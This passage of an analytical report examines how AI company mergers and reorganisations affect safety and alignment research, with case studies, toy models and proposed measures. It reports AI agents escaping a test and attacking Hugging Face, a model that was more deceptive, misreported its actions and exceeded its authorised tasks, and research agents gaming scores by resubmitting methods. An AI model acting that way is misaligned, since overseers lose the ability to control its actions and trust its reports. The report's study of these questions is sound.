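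The effects of opening a site give a rough idea of what it contributes to its area. NBER's *The Geographic Expansion of Innovative Firms* finds that when an innovative company expands into a new area, local inventors at other companies cite its patents more, by about 25% after ten years. Other local companies in the same technology also become about 10% more efficient at patenting. A closure may not reverse all of these gains. If the researchers take jobs nearby, as many of Microsoft's could, much of their knowledge stays in the area, whereas inventors who leave Rochester take their knowledge with them.

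## What has happened to safety and long-horizon research when AI companies merged or reorganised?

Since 2023 several AI companies have merged or hired another company's staff as a group, and some of them lost or dismissed safety staff soon afterwards. But OpenAI has broken up several safety teams without merging, so a cut that follows a merger might have happened anyway.

AI companies use "safety" to cover alignment research, tests for dangerous abilities, protection against hackers, and filters on chatbot output. News reports rarely separate these, so the cases below are only a rough guide to what happens to alignment research.

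### SpaceX and xAI

In February 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI, his AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Two xAI co-founders resigned within days, bringing departures to half of the founding team, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI's Founding Team* (2026). One of them was Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, according to Nolan's *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, stayed on as a safety adviser.

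The safety team may have gone too. Former employees told The Verge that xAI had cut the team and kept only basic filters, such as those against child sexual abuse material. World Journal's *馬斯克合併xAI與SpaceX 引發離職潮 前員工曝內部2亂象* relays these interviews in Chinese and describes Musk's plan for the reorganised company, which had divisions for the main Grok model and voice, coding, images and video, and automating office work, but none for safety. One former employee called safety a "dead org", as Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness* also reports. Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to make the company faster, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

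All three articles repeat what a few unnamed people told The Verge after leaving, so the evidence is thinner than the number of articles suggests. Those people had motives to complain, but their complaint about weak safeguards is easy to believe because Grok had produced sexualised images of children.

It is less clear that the merger caused any of this. CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026. He claims that Ba rejected the safety measures he wanted and dismissed him in September 2025, five months before the SpaceX deal and just before he was due to talk to the company's leaders about safety. If he is right, xAI was neglecting safety while it was still independent, and it may have lost little safety work when Ba resigned. But these are one side's claims in a lawsuit. Kim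 also says Musk expected proper safety testing, while one of the former employees The Verge interviewed said Musk saw safety as a kind of censorship.

The timing also depends on which merger one counts. xAI bought Musk's social network, X, in March 2025, six months before Kim lost his job.

The SpaceX deal gave xAI staff another reason to leave. xAI's shareholders received new shares worth about $250 billion, and some employees who held shares left to start their own companies. Studies of inventors usually can't distinguish those who left because they disliked the new owner from those who left because the sale had made them rich.

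The merged company also cut product teams. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that SpaceX laid off about 60 people, most of the team that worked on Grok Imagine, its tool for making videos and images. So SpaceX did not single out safety, but it still had other products, whereas closing the only safety team would leave nobody whose main job was safety.

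In September 2026, seven months after the merger, SpaceX released a new model, Grok 4.7. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the model included safety upgrades. Somebody at the company was therefore still working on safety, but this doesn't show that the company had a research group again, because engineers can make a product safer by adjusting filters.

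### Google Brain and DeepMind

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who had led DeepMind, took charge. Both laboratories built large AI models, so the studies of mergers between overlapping drug companies suggest that research would decline afterwards.

Google DeepMind's alignment group grew quickly around the time of the 2023 merger between DeepMind and Google Brain. Rohin Shah and other leaders of the group wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, so it had nearly doubled since the start of 2023. These figures are self-reported, and part of the 2023 growth came before the merger. Spending on AI was also rising quickly everywhere after the success of ChatGPT, so the group might have grown as fast or faster without the merger. Still, this is the clearest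 case of an alignment group that did well after two AI laboratories combined. One reason may be that most of the alignment work had been at DeepMind, so the new unit had few duplicate teams to cut.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold back strategically important ones on generative AI for six months. Competition with OpenAI is a more likely reason than the merger, though a count of papers would not show which was responsible.

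In 2026 Google began moving a different group, its 90-person AI responsibility team, out of Google DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports concern that the team will lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. The move would not change a count of jobs, but it may change how early the team sees a new model and whether it can delay a release, neither of which people outside Google can observe.

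### Hiring a safety company's staff

Large companies have also bought small firms that protect AI systems. Many of these firms sell security software. Cisco bought one, Robust Intelligence, in 2024, and Check Point agreed to buy another, Lakera, in 2025. We can learn little about this kind of work from Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, because Inflection was known for a chatbot and not for safety research.

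Virtue AI made tools that search AI systems for weaknesses and block harmful behaviour while the systems run, and it had worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and a US government standards agency. In June 2026 Meta hired its three founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, along with other staff. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta was letting them go by early October. Andy Stone, a spokesman for Meta, blamed clashing styles of work and said that the company's AI division was still focused on safety and alignment.

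Acquired staff often leave early, but they rarely leave this early or all together, and in this case the employer ended the arrangement. Stone's explanation resembles Kim's idea of a mismatch between employer and acquired staff, but Stone was speaking for the company that had just dismissed them.

Virtue AI doesn't fit the usual account of why companies cut safety research, because its work had paying customers and gave results quickly. According to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*, Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the AI division, and Koyejo to the head of FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research laboratory. So a team from one small company would have had managers in two parts of a very large one. Meta could also buy similar tools from other firms, which makes a team like this easier to replace than a group working on a question nobody else is studying.

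Deals like this can harm companies outside them. Before June, rival AI developers could pay the same specialists to test their systems, but a rival would be unlikely to give Meta's employees the access such tests require. This loss would not appear in any measure of Meta's own research.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, for $12.93 billion. The deal still needed regulatory approval when the companies announced it (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Buys AI Hub Hugging Face For $12.9 Billion*), so it is too early to look for effects on research.

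Nvidia has already made its promises public, however. Jensen Huang wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Hugging Face's site would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion* reports that the staff will join Nvidia and continue their work under the Hugging Face name. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, approached Nvidia himself. A year earlier he had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, and he has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

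These promises cover access to the site but not research, and the Bell Labs merger showed that a promise protects only the work it covers. Huang also expects Nvidia's engineers to improve safety and model evaluation there, but he gave no budget or staff numbers.

For alignment research, access to Hugging Face's site may matter more than the work of its own staff. Researchers outside the large AI companies need models that they can download and examine, and Hugging Face hosts more than three million. These researchers could carry on if Nvidia kept its promises but cut every researcher at Hugging Face, whereas many would find their work harder if Nvidia kept the staff researchers but began to favour some developers' models.

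### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date.

Both leaders left in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had been short of computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never came close to receiving its 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

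Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team would soon have had a much smaller share of the company's computing than the promise suggested. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and promised the team 20 of them, or 5 a year for four years. If the whole company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the team's share would fall from 5% in the first year to 0.6% in the fourth.

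After the team ended, Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, so the field lost much less of their research than OpenAI did. OpenAI still published a paper that they had co-written in June 2024. It was about sparse autoencoders, which break up a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Papers take months to write, so a count of publications would have shown OpenAI's loss late, if at all.

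OpenAI kept reorganising. It disbanded a team that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for more powerful AI in October 2024, and another that dealt with the company's mission in February 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and OpenAI was merging safety with research under a new vice-president. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also describes a single executive in charge of both.

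Putting safety research and product development under one executive can help or hurt safety work. Safety researchers may get earlier access to new models, and their methods may be easier to build into products. But the same person then has to decide whether to delay a release for a safety test, and nobody of equal rank has the job of arguing for the test.

It can be hard to establish even that a team has ended, as with OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's own AI agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Two other articles add little independent evidence. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining'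 process* (Dent, 2026) gives the story second-hand, and *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) is based on the Financial Times report, with OpenAI's denial added.

The two sides mostly agree that senior staff in existing teams took over separate subjects, such as biological risks and hacking. Nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says these staff all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists if its members work in different groups. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. That worry is reasonable if Jain's staff only collect results from each group, and weaker if they compare the results and can stop a release.

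Dismissing a few people can do more damage than renaming a team. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who made the dismissals public on 8 October 2026. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, and that he believed OpenAI fired him for these warnings. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI gave no details of what they had done, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

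OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers may matter more for its effect on other staff than for the loss of the three. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (Indian Express, 2026) reports their fear that former colleagues will stop raising concerns or working with outside organisations. Vardi had a similar worry about the researchers who stayed at Microsoft after it closed one laboratory.

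### Cuts at FAIR and a transfer at Anthropic

Meta's FAIR is the best-known recent case of cuts to long-horizon AI research. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, some at FAIR and others in product and infrastructure teams. It spared TBD Lab, a new group building its most advanced models. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR in 2013, left soon afterwards to start his own company. FAIR survived, and Koyejo was due to join it the following June.

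Sparing TBD Lab fits the idea that companies protect work close to their next product, but the cuts at FAIR may be connected to a deal. Alexandr Wang, who ran the division, joined Meta in June 2025 when it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of his company, Scale AI. A purchase can bring in a manager who then reorganises laboratories that had nothing to do with it. But Meta was already struggling to keep up with its rivals, and another new manager might have made the same cuts.

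Companies sometimes move people towards safety-related work. In August 2026, after incidents during tests of its AI systems, Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. None of these is alignment research, and Anthropic could move the engineers back just as quickly. But the transfer took engineers away from products and was far larger than most of the cuts to safety teams described here. A visible failure can make protective work urgent even when nobody will pay extra for it. This does not always happen, since OpenAI reportedly broke up its Preparedness team soon after an incident.

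### How often teams end without a merger

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Case | Merger or hiring deal? | What happened to the group | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2026 | Yes, SpaceX | Safety lead left; safety team reportedly cut | Company posts; unnamed former staff |
| Google Brain and DeepMind, 2023 | Yes, inside one company | Alignment group nearly doubled by August 2024 | The group's leaders |
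| Virtue AI, 2026 | Yes, hired by Meta | Dismissed after about four months | Meta's spokesman |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes, Nvidia; approval needed | Too early to tell | Both companies' plans |
| OpenAI Superalignment, 2024 | No | Dissolved; leaders left, others moved | OpenAI and Leike; unnamed sources on computing |
| OpenAI Preparedness, 2026 | No | Work split among other teams | Financial Times; OpenAI disputes "disbanded" |
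| Meta's FAIR, 2025 | Partly, after the Scale AI deal | Smaller, but still open | Meta |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No | About 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Anthropic |

OpenAI's record gives a rough idea of how often such teams end anyway. It broke up four teams in the three years from July 2023, or 1.33 a year, counting the disputed Preparedness case. If break-ups happened at random at a steady rate r, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 1 − e<sup>−r</sup>, which is 74% at that rate. Without the Preparedness case, the rate is one a year and the chance is 63%.

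If a company that broke up safety teams as often as OpenAI merged with another, and the merger had no effect on those teams, there would still be roughly a two-in-three chance that at least one team would be broken up within a year. A break-up after a merger is therefore weak evidence that the merger caused it, unless the company had rarely broken up teams before. OpenAI is probably an extreme example, because it has had more such teams than most companies and journalists watch it closely. For a company that broke up one team every five years, the same calculation gives an 18% chance, so a break-up soon after a merger would be stronger evidence.

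These numbers don't measure how much research was lost. Someone could count the same event as a complete loss because the team no longer exists, or as no loss because everyone still has a job. Better measures would be how many people still spend most of their time on the same questions, how much computing power they have, and whether they can publish their work or delay a release. Only the Superalignment case has much public evidence about computing power, and it came from people who had left or who spoke anonymously.

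The cases that reach the news are a biased sample, as the famous corporate laboratories are, and acquired companies too small for journalists to follow are missing.

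## What do these findings predict for alignment research after a consolidation?

Mergers between AI companies are too few and too recent to show how consolidation, meaning a fall in the number of independent AI companies, affects alignment research. Any prediction has to rely on evidence from other industries, above all the drug industry. The usual reasons for expecting cuts are that alignment research is slow to produce returns, earns little and is easy to drop. Each reason applies to only some kinds of alignment research.

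### Is alignment research slow to pay off?

Some alignment research is a long way from practical use. Theorists ask how people could check the work of an AI system that knows more than they do, and nobody can fully test an answer until such a system exists. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal computations, would have to understand far more of a model than they do now before a company could rely on their work to rule out hidden aims.

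Other alignment work is useful within weeks. Post-training, in which developers shape the behaviour of a model already trained on a large body of text, affects the next release. Testers have to report before that release, and staff who monitor AI agents look for misbehaviour as the agents work.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of this quick work on their own. They chose ten known faults, including deception, flattery of users and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's rules. For each fault, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score from standard tests and tried again. The top-scoring method beat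 the untrained model for all ten faults on a separate test that the agents never saw.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had each published on at least one of the faults, to spend up to eight hours on an idea. The researchers' ideas covered seven faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the training chips, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960. A researcher at $150 an hour cost up to $1,200 for one idea.

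The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Two of the three authors are also affiliated with Anthropic. But the agents came close to Anthropic's own results in another experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training.

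The method works only where a good test already exists. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to judge, which includes most of the slow work. Automation may therefore make the quick part of alignment research faster and cheaper without speeding up the slow part.

A new owner could conclude that it no longer needs many people for the quick part. Similarly, OpenAI folded its robotics team into other groups after deciding that its general-purpose models could handle the work without a separate team, according to Ryan in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. Pressure to control spending also played a part. In alignment, though, people still have to decide what to test for and check that the agents are honest. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the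 same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

### Does it earn little?

Few customers pay for alignment research itself, but many pay for models that do what they are told. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

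OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, where it would have handled complex tasks with less human help. A customer can't safely leave an agent alone for hours if its account of what it did may be false, so fixing that fault improves the product. But safety work can also conflict with product goals. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing its tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

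OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is a single case, made under unusual scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and another of its models got into an Australian health database. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls it a rare case of a large developer shelving a model on safety grounds. In the short run the tests also kept OpenAI from launching a product, so a new owner looking only at this year's sales could see the testers as an expense.

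The financial value of testing depends on how much the owner would lose from a failure. Suppose a new model would earn 300, but tests suggest a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the owner 4,000. The expected loss is 400, so shelving the model saves 100. If the accident would cost only 2,000, the expected loss is 200, and an owner that cares only about its own profit releases the model.

Alignment work that attracts customers is safer from cost-cutting but more exposed to a loss of competition. Lefouili and Madio describe a model by Federico and colleagues (2018) of research that improves an existing product. As in the models of discovery, a merged company gains nothing by taking customers from itself. Suppose that making an AI model more reliable costs a company 8 and brings in 10, of which 4 comes from customers who leave a particular competitor. If the company merges with that competitor,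 the work brings in only 6, less than it costs. In the simulations by Federico and colleagues, the remaining rivals did more research, but not enough to make up for the merged company's reduction, unless the merger also made the companies more efficient.

This argument hardly applies to theory and most interpretability research, which win few customers now. Because that work earns little, it depends on an owner who values it for other reasons.

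### Is it easy to cut?

AI companies publish neither their alignment budgets nor their staff numbers, but the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough count of safety staff at the leading laboratories (Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* summarises her figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, two or three at xAI, and the remaining 170 or so at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The count has no clear definition of safety, so the share doing alignment research could be lower, but it may also miss people who do such work alongside other duties.

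Safety teams are so small that cutting them would save little. A buyer that had promised to reduce staff by 10% would get only about a third of the way there by dismissing every safety employee at all four companies. Managers can also move computing power from safety researchers to product teams without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly lost computing power this way, so a cut in computing power is probably more likely than layoffs, and harder for outsiders to see.

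A small group also has few people to defend it. Fortune (2024) quoted a former OpenAI researcher as saying that colleagues focused on the safety of AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, were becoming "increasingly marginalized". Fortune also reported that several prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought the safety community's worries about a threat to humanity were overhyped. A buyer whose managers share that view would see little to lose by ending long-term alignment research, even if it kept the tests its products need.

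After a consolidation, the strongest protection for alignment research may be the company's staff. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that AI companies fear their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. Wiblin is campaigning for more such pressure, so he has a reason to think it works. But Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reports that several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week in February 2026, with no merger involved. The threat of leaving is weaker after a consolidation because staff have fewer other companies to go to.

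Testing and post-training are therefore hard to cut altogether while a company keeps releasing models. Theory and interpretability are easier to cut, because the next release can go ahead without them.

### What each cause predicts

Because the causes work separately, a merger could reduce alignment research through one and increase it through another. The confidence ratings in the table are rough judgements of how well the evidence applies to alignment.

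| Cause | Predicted effect on alignment research | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer ends work that threatens its sales | Little | Cunningham and colleagues on overlapping drugs | Fairly high |
| Buyer combines duplicate teams | Fewer people, with less harm where they did the same work | Haucap and colleagues on drug mergers | Moderate |
| Staff leave after the deal | Less output, mostly in the first few years | Ornaghi and Cassi; Verginer and Riccaboni | High on direction, low on size |
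| Debt or savings targets | Cuts to slow research, if the buyer borrowed heavily | Hall on debt; buyout studies disagree | Low |
| Buyer has no alignment programme | Deeper cuts | Malek and colleagues on diabetes drugs | Low to moderate |
| Fewer companies compete on reliability | Less post-training and testing | Models in Lefouili and Madio | Low to moderate |
| Fewer independent teams | Fewer approaches tried | Mostly theory | Low |
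| Owner keeps more of the benefit of safety | More spending | Theory of spillovers | Low |
| Less pressure to release first | More time for tests | Theory | Low |

The motive for a killer acquisition is weak because a better way of training a model to be honest doesn't take sales from the buyer's chatbot. A company with a profitable AI model usually gains if an alignment method succeeds.

The exception is research that threatens a product or design the owner wants to use. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had raised concerns about new model designs that could speed up progress but make the systems harder to understand. OpenAI denies that it fired them for raising concerns. Any company that has invested in such a design has some reason to dislike research that counts against it. A merger makes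 a difference only if the buyer is committed to the design and the company it buys was free to criticise it.

Combining duplicate teams is a more likely reason for cuts. Ornaghi and Cassi cite an earlier finding that drug companies cut R&D more after a merger when their technologies overlapped more. They also cite Comanor and Scherer (2013), who argue that merged companies end projects that managers often mistake for duplicates. Two groups training models to resist the same known tricks probably do overlap, but two interpretability groups might look the same to an executive while pursuing incompatible ideas.

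How much merger debt matters depends on how the buyer pays. SpaceX paid for xAI with new shares, which add no interest payments. A company that borrowed to buy an AI laboratory would have to pay interest on top of the laboratory's computing bills.

In the diabetes study, early projects did worst under buyers with no diabetes research, which suggests that the buyer's expertise matters more than the overlap. By analogy, a phone company or chipmaker with no alignment group would probably cut more alignment research than an AI company that has one. Although it would have no duplicate team to remove, it would have nobody who could judge the work or argue for it at a budget meeting. Late-stage drug projects did better with newcomers, so an inexperienced buyer might keep a finished testing tool but drop the research that could produce the next one.

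Possible buyers differ widely in this respect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing safety grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. If the analogy holds, being bought by one of these companies would be worse for an alignment team than being bought by one near the top of the index. This prediction is tentative because the good results for expert buyers come from only a few deals.

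A consolidation may also reduce the number of approaches being tried. Suppose five companies each have an independent 20% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If two of them merge and the new owner keeps only one of their teams, the chance falls to 59%. To bring it back to 67%, the remaining team would have to raise its chance of success from 20% to 36%.

Chen and colleagues' agents quickly settled on one kind of solution for each fault. For example, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery had the model learn from its own honest answers. Yet how widely the agents explored was unrelated to how well they scored. Variety may matter little when a test can identify the best method within an hour, but it matters more for slow research, where people can argue for years over which approach is right and a merged company may have to choose before anyone knows.

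### A team of 100

Staff losses are the best-documented harm from being acquired. The table shows how many of its 100 alignment researchers a hypothetical company would lose after being bought, beyond normal turnover, if they behaved like the inventors at acquired drug companies.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who stop | 7.6 | 17.5 |
| Researchers who move to another employer | 12.2 | 18.9 |
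| Total leavers | 20 | 36 |
| Output lost, counting five years before the deal and five after | 6% | 11% |
| Output lost, counting only the five years after | 15% | 29% |

The first output figure uses Ornaghi and Cassi's estimate that each leaver's output falls by about 30%, so 20 leavers reduce the team's total output by 6%. The second figure excludes work done before the deal, so someone who stops doing research loses 100% of their output and someone who moves loses about 59%.

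These are losses to research as a whole, and the merged company itself loses more. The figures also leave out any drop in output among the researchers who stay. If they all stayed and, like the drug inventors, produced 23% less than expected, the loss over the five years after the deal would rise to 33–43%. Adding the two kinds of leaver slightly overstates the total, because the estimates for moves cover only inventors who patented again.

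Drug inventors may be a poor guide to losses in alignment research. The purchases may not have caused all of the inventors' additional departures. Alignment researchers are also in demand, so more of them would probably move to another employer and fewer would stop doing research. Moving may also disrupt their work less, because a researcher who studies AI models needs mainly computing power and a model to study, whereas a chemist may need a new laboratory and new compounds. If all 36 moved and each lost only 20% of their output, the total loss would be about 7%.

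Deal size supports the same prediction. Ornaghi and Cassi found that departures rose by 3 to 5 percentage points less in deals worth more than €5 billion, and the purchase of a leading AI company would be far larger than that. But exits rose by about the same amount in large and small deals.

Other differences would make the loss worse. Drug inventors who moved took about three years to recover most of their output. Three years is short in drug research, but AI companies release several generations of models in that time, and a method for checking one generation may be useless for the next. A researcher who leaves an AI company also loses access to its unreleased models and internal tools. Researchers who joined a safety-focused company for its aims may be quicker to leave a new owner than chemists who mainly wanted a good laboratory.

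### The case that consolidation would help

People who favour consolidation can argue that competition is the main threat to alignment research. An AI company that delays a release to finish its tests loses customers to rivals that don't wait. Suppose a month's delay would cost a company 12 in lost sales, 4 to each of three rivals, and would prevent expected harm worth 10 to the company. It releases the model untested. If it merges with one of the rivals, the merged company keeps the sales that would have gone to that rival, so the delay costs only 8 and it waits. In the model by Federico and colleagues, merged companies put less effort into discovery. People who favour consolidation can see this as a benefit too, because less effort on making AI more powerful could leave more time to make it safe.

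A larger company also has more to lose from an accident that damages the whole industry. If an accident would cost AI companies a total of 100 in lost customers and tighter rules, a company with a fifth of the market would lose 20. It wouldn't spend 30 to prevent the accident, but two such companies would if they merged, because together they would lose 40. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's research leaders have said keeping AI systems open to monitoring requires a commitment from the whole industry. Such a commitment should be easier to reach among three companies than among eight.

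Alignment research needs computing power, too. Chen and colleagues warn that the harder faults may appear only when an agent has worked for days, so studying them could require many long and expensive runs. A small company may be unable to pay for these, and its researchers may never work with the most capable models. Being acquired might solve both problems. Combined teams can also share results more freely. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading one another's findings, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 23.3% when the agents could share. But they ran each version only once, and people in a merged company may share less readily than agents on a common forum.

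Finally, the alternative to a purchase may be bankruptcy. Suppose an AI company has a 40% chance of surviving on its own, and would keep all 100 of its alignment researchers if it did. Without a purchase, it would keep 40 of them on average, so a buyer that is sure to keep 60 is better for the team, even though news reports would describe a 40% cut. Some researchers would find similar work elsewhere either way, which narrows the difference but doesn't reverse it. In general, a purchase is better for the team if the share of researchers the buyer keeps is higher than the company's chance of survival.

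The rescue argument is the strongest of these, because it requires only that the company is really failing and that the buyer keeps some of its work. The argument about racing depends on who merges. If two leading companies combine, the merged company has one fewer rival to fear. If two lagging companies combine, they may gain enough computing power to rejoin the race. Lefouili and Madio cite Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the European Commission, which argues that some mergers could be justified because companies need to pool resources to compete globally. Pooling resources may be good for research, but its purpose in Draghi's argument is to help companies compete harder.

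Size also doesn't guarantee that a company will spend more on safety. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, published five months after the much larger SpaceX took it over. Meta, also very large, rose from sixth to fourth. xAI's fall may reflect problems that began before the merger, but its bigger owner's resources had not visibly fixed them.

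### What would make cuts less likely

How well an alignment team does after a merger probably depends most on why the buyer made the purchase and on the buyer's own expertise. If the buyer wants the team's work and has a senior researcher who understands it, the team should do better than if the buyer mainly wanted a chatbot or data centres. Managers may also be able to help by giving the team joint projects with the buyer's researchers. Drug inventors who worked with the buyer's staff lost almost no output, though they were more productive to begin with.

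Deal terms can help protect alignment research, depending on what they guarantee. A buyer can keep a promise to retain a team while giving it no computing power. A promise of a fixed amount of computing power matters less as the company grows, as OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team would have. Better terms would guarantee the team a share of the company's computing power each year and the right to publish, and would name someone outside the company to check compliance. Buyers will resist these terms because they limit what a buyer can do with its purchase, so a target has the most power to insist on them when several companies want to buy it.

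Paying for a merger in shares instead of borrowed money would remove one source of pressure. A rule, set before the deal, that no model is released until the alignment team has reported on it would remove another. The rule would make the team's work part of releasing models, which the owner needs to do, just as testers' work was part of OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. It would protect testing much better than theoretical research. Long-term research may need money that the merged company doesn't control, such as a fund set aside at the time of the sale.

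A company has a reason to treat its alignment researchers well if they can easily find work elsewhere. Each merger between AI companies removes one possible employer, so competition authorities that care about this research could consider who else would hire the researchers, as well as prices.

### What outsiders could measure

The simplest and most useful measure is how many of the target's alignment researchers still work on the same questions a year after the deal closes, whether for the merged company or for anyone else. Someone could list the researchers and their questions from papers and public profiles beforehand, then check the list a year afterward. A similar list for an AI company that did not merge would show how many people leave without a merger.

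It is hard to tell whether a merger caused departures from a small team. If 15% of researchers normally leave each year, a team of ten has an 18% chance of losing three or more in a year without any merger. A team of 100 would almost never lose 35 by chance, unless people tend to leave together, as they often do when a leader goes.

Publications are a weaker guide. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tries to estimate how much of the companies' research concerns safety by counting what they publish. A commenter objected that leading companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, although many still publish commercially useful safety work. If a company published 5 of its 90 capabilities projects and 8 of its 10 safety projects, safety would be 10% of its research but 62% of its publications. A merger that changed the publication policy could greatly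 change safety's share of publications without changing its share of research.

Job advertisements show what a company plans to do next. Epoch AI, a research group, found that over a year sales and related roles grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. The same method could track alignment roles at a merged company. Epoch AI warns that postings describe the jobs a company wants to fill, not its current staff, and that a single posting may lead to one hire, ten or none. A merged company might post no alignment jobs because it already has enough researchers from both sides.

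Safety rankings such as the Future of Life Institute's are easy to follow over time, but a company's rank also changes when others improve, so the grades and the evidence behind them are more informative.

Computing power and internal influence matter most, and only insiders can see them. Some outsiders now have partial access. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic agreed to give staff of the non-profit METR access similar to its own employees', including office space and internal tools but not model designs. OpenAI ran a trial with METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, and METR said OpenAI had removed some findings from what METR could share. If such an arrangement continued through a merger, the outside researchers could compare the alignment team's share of computing power before and after, and record how often the team's objections delayed a release. If the new owner ended the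 arrangement, that would be a warning sign that anyone could see.
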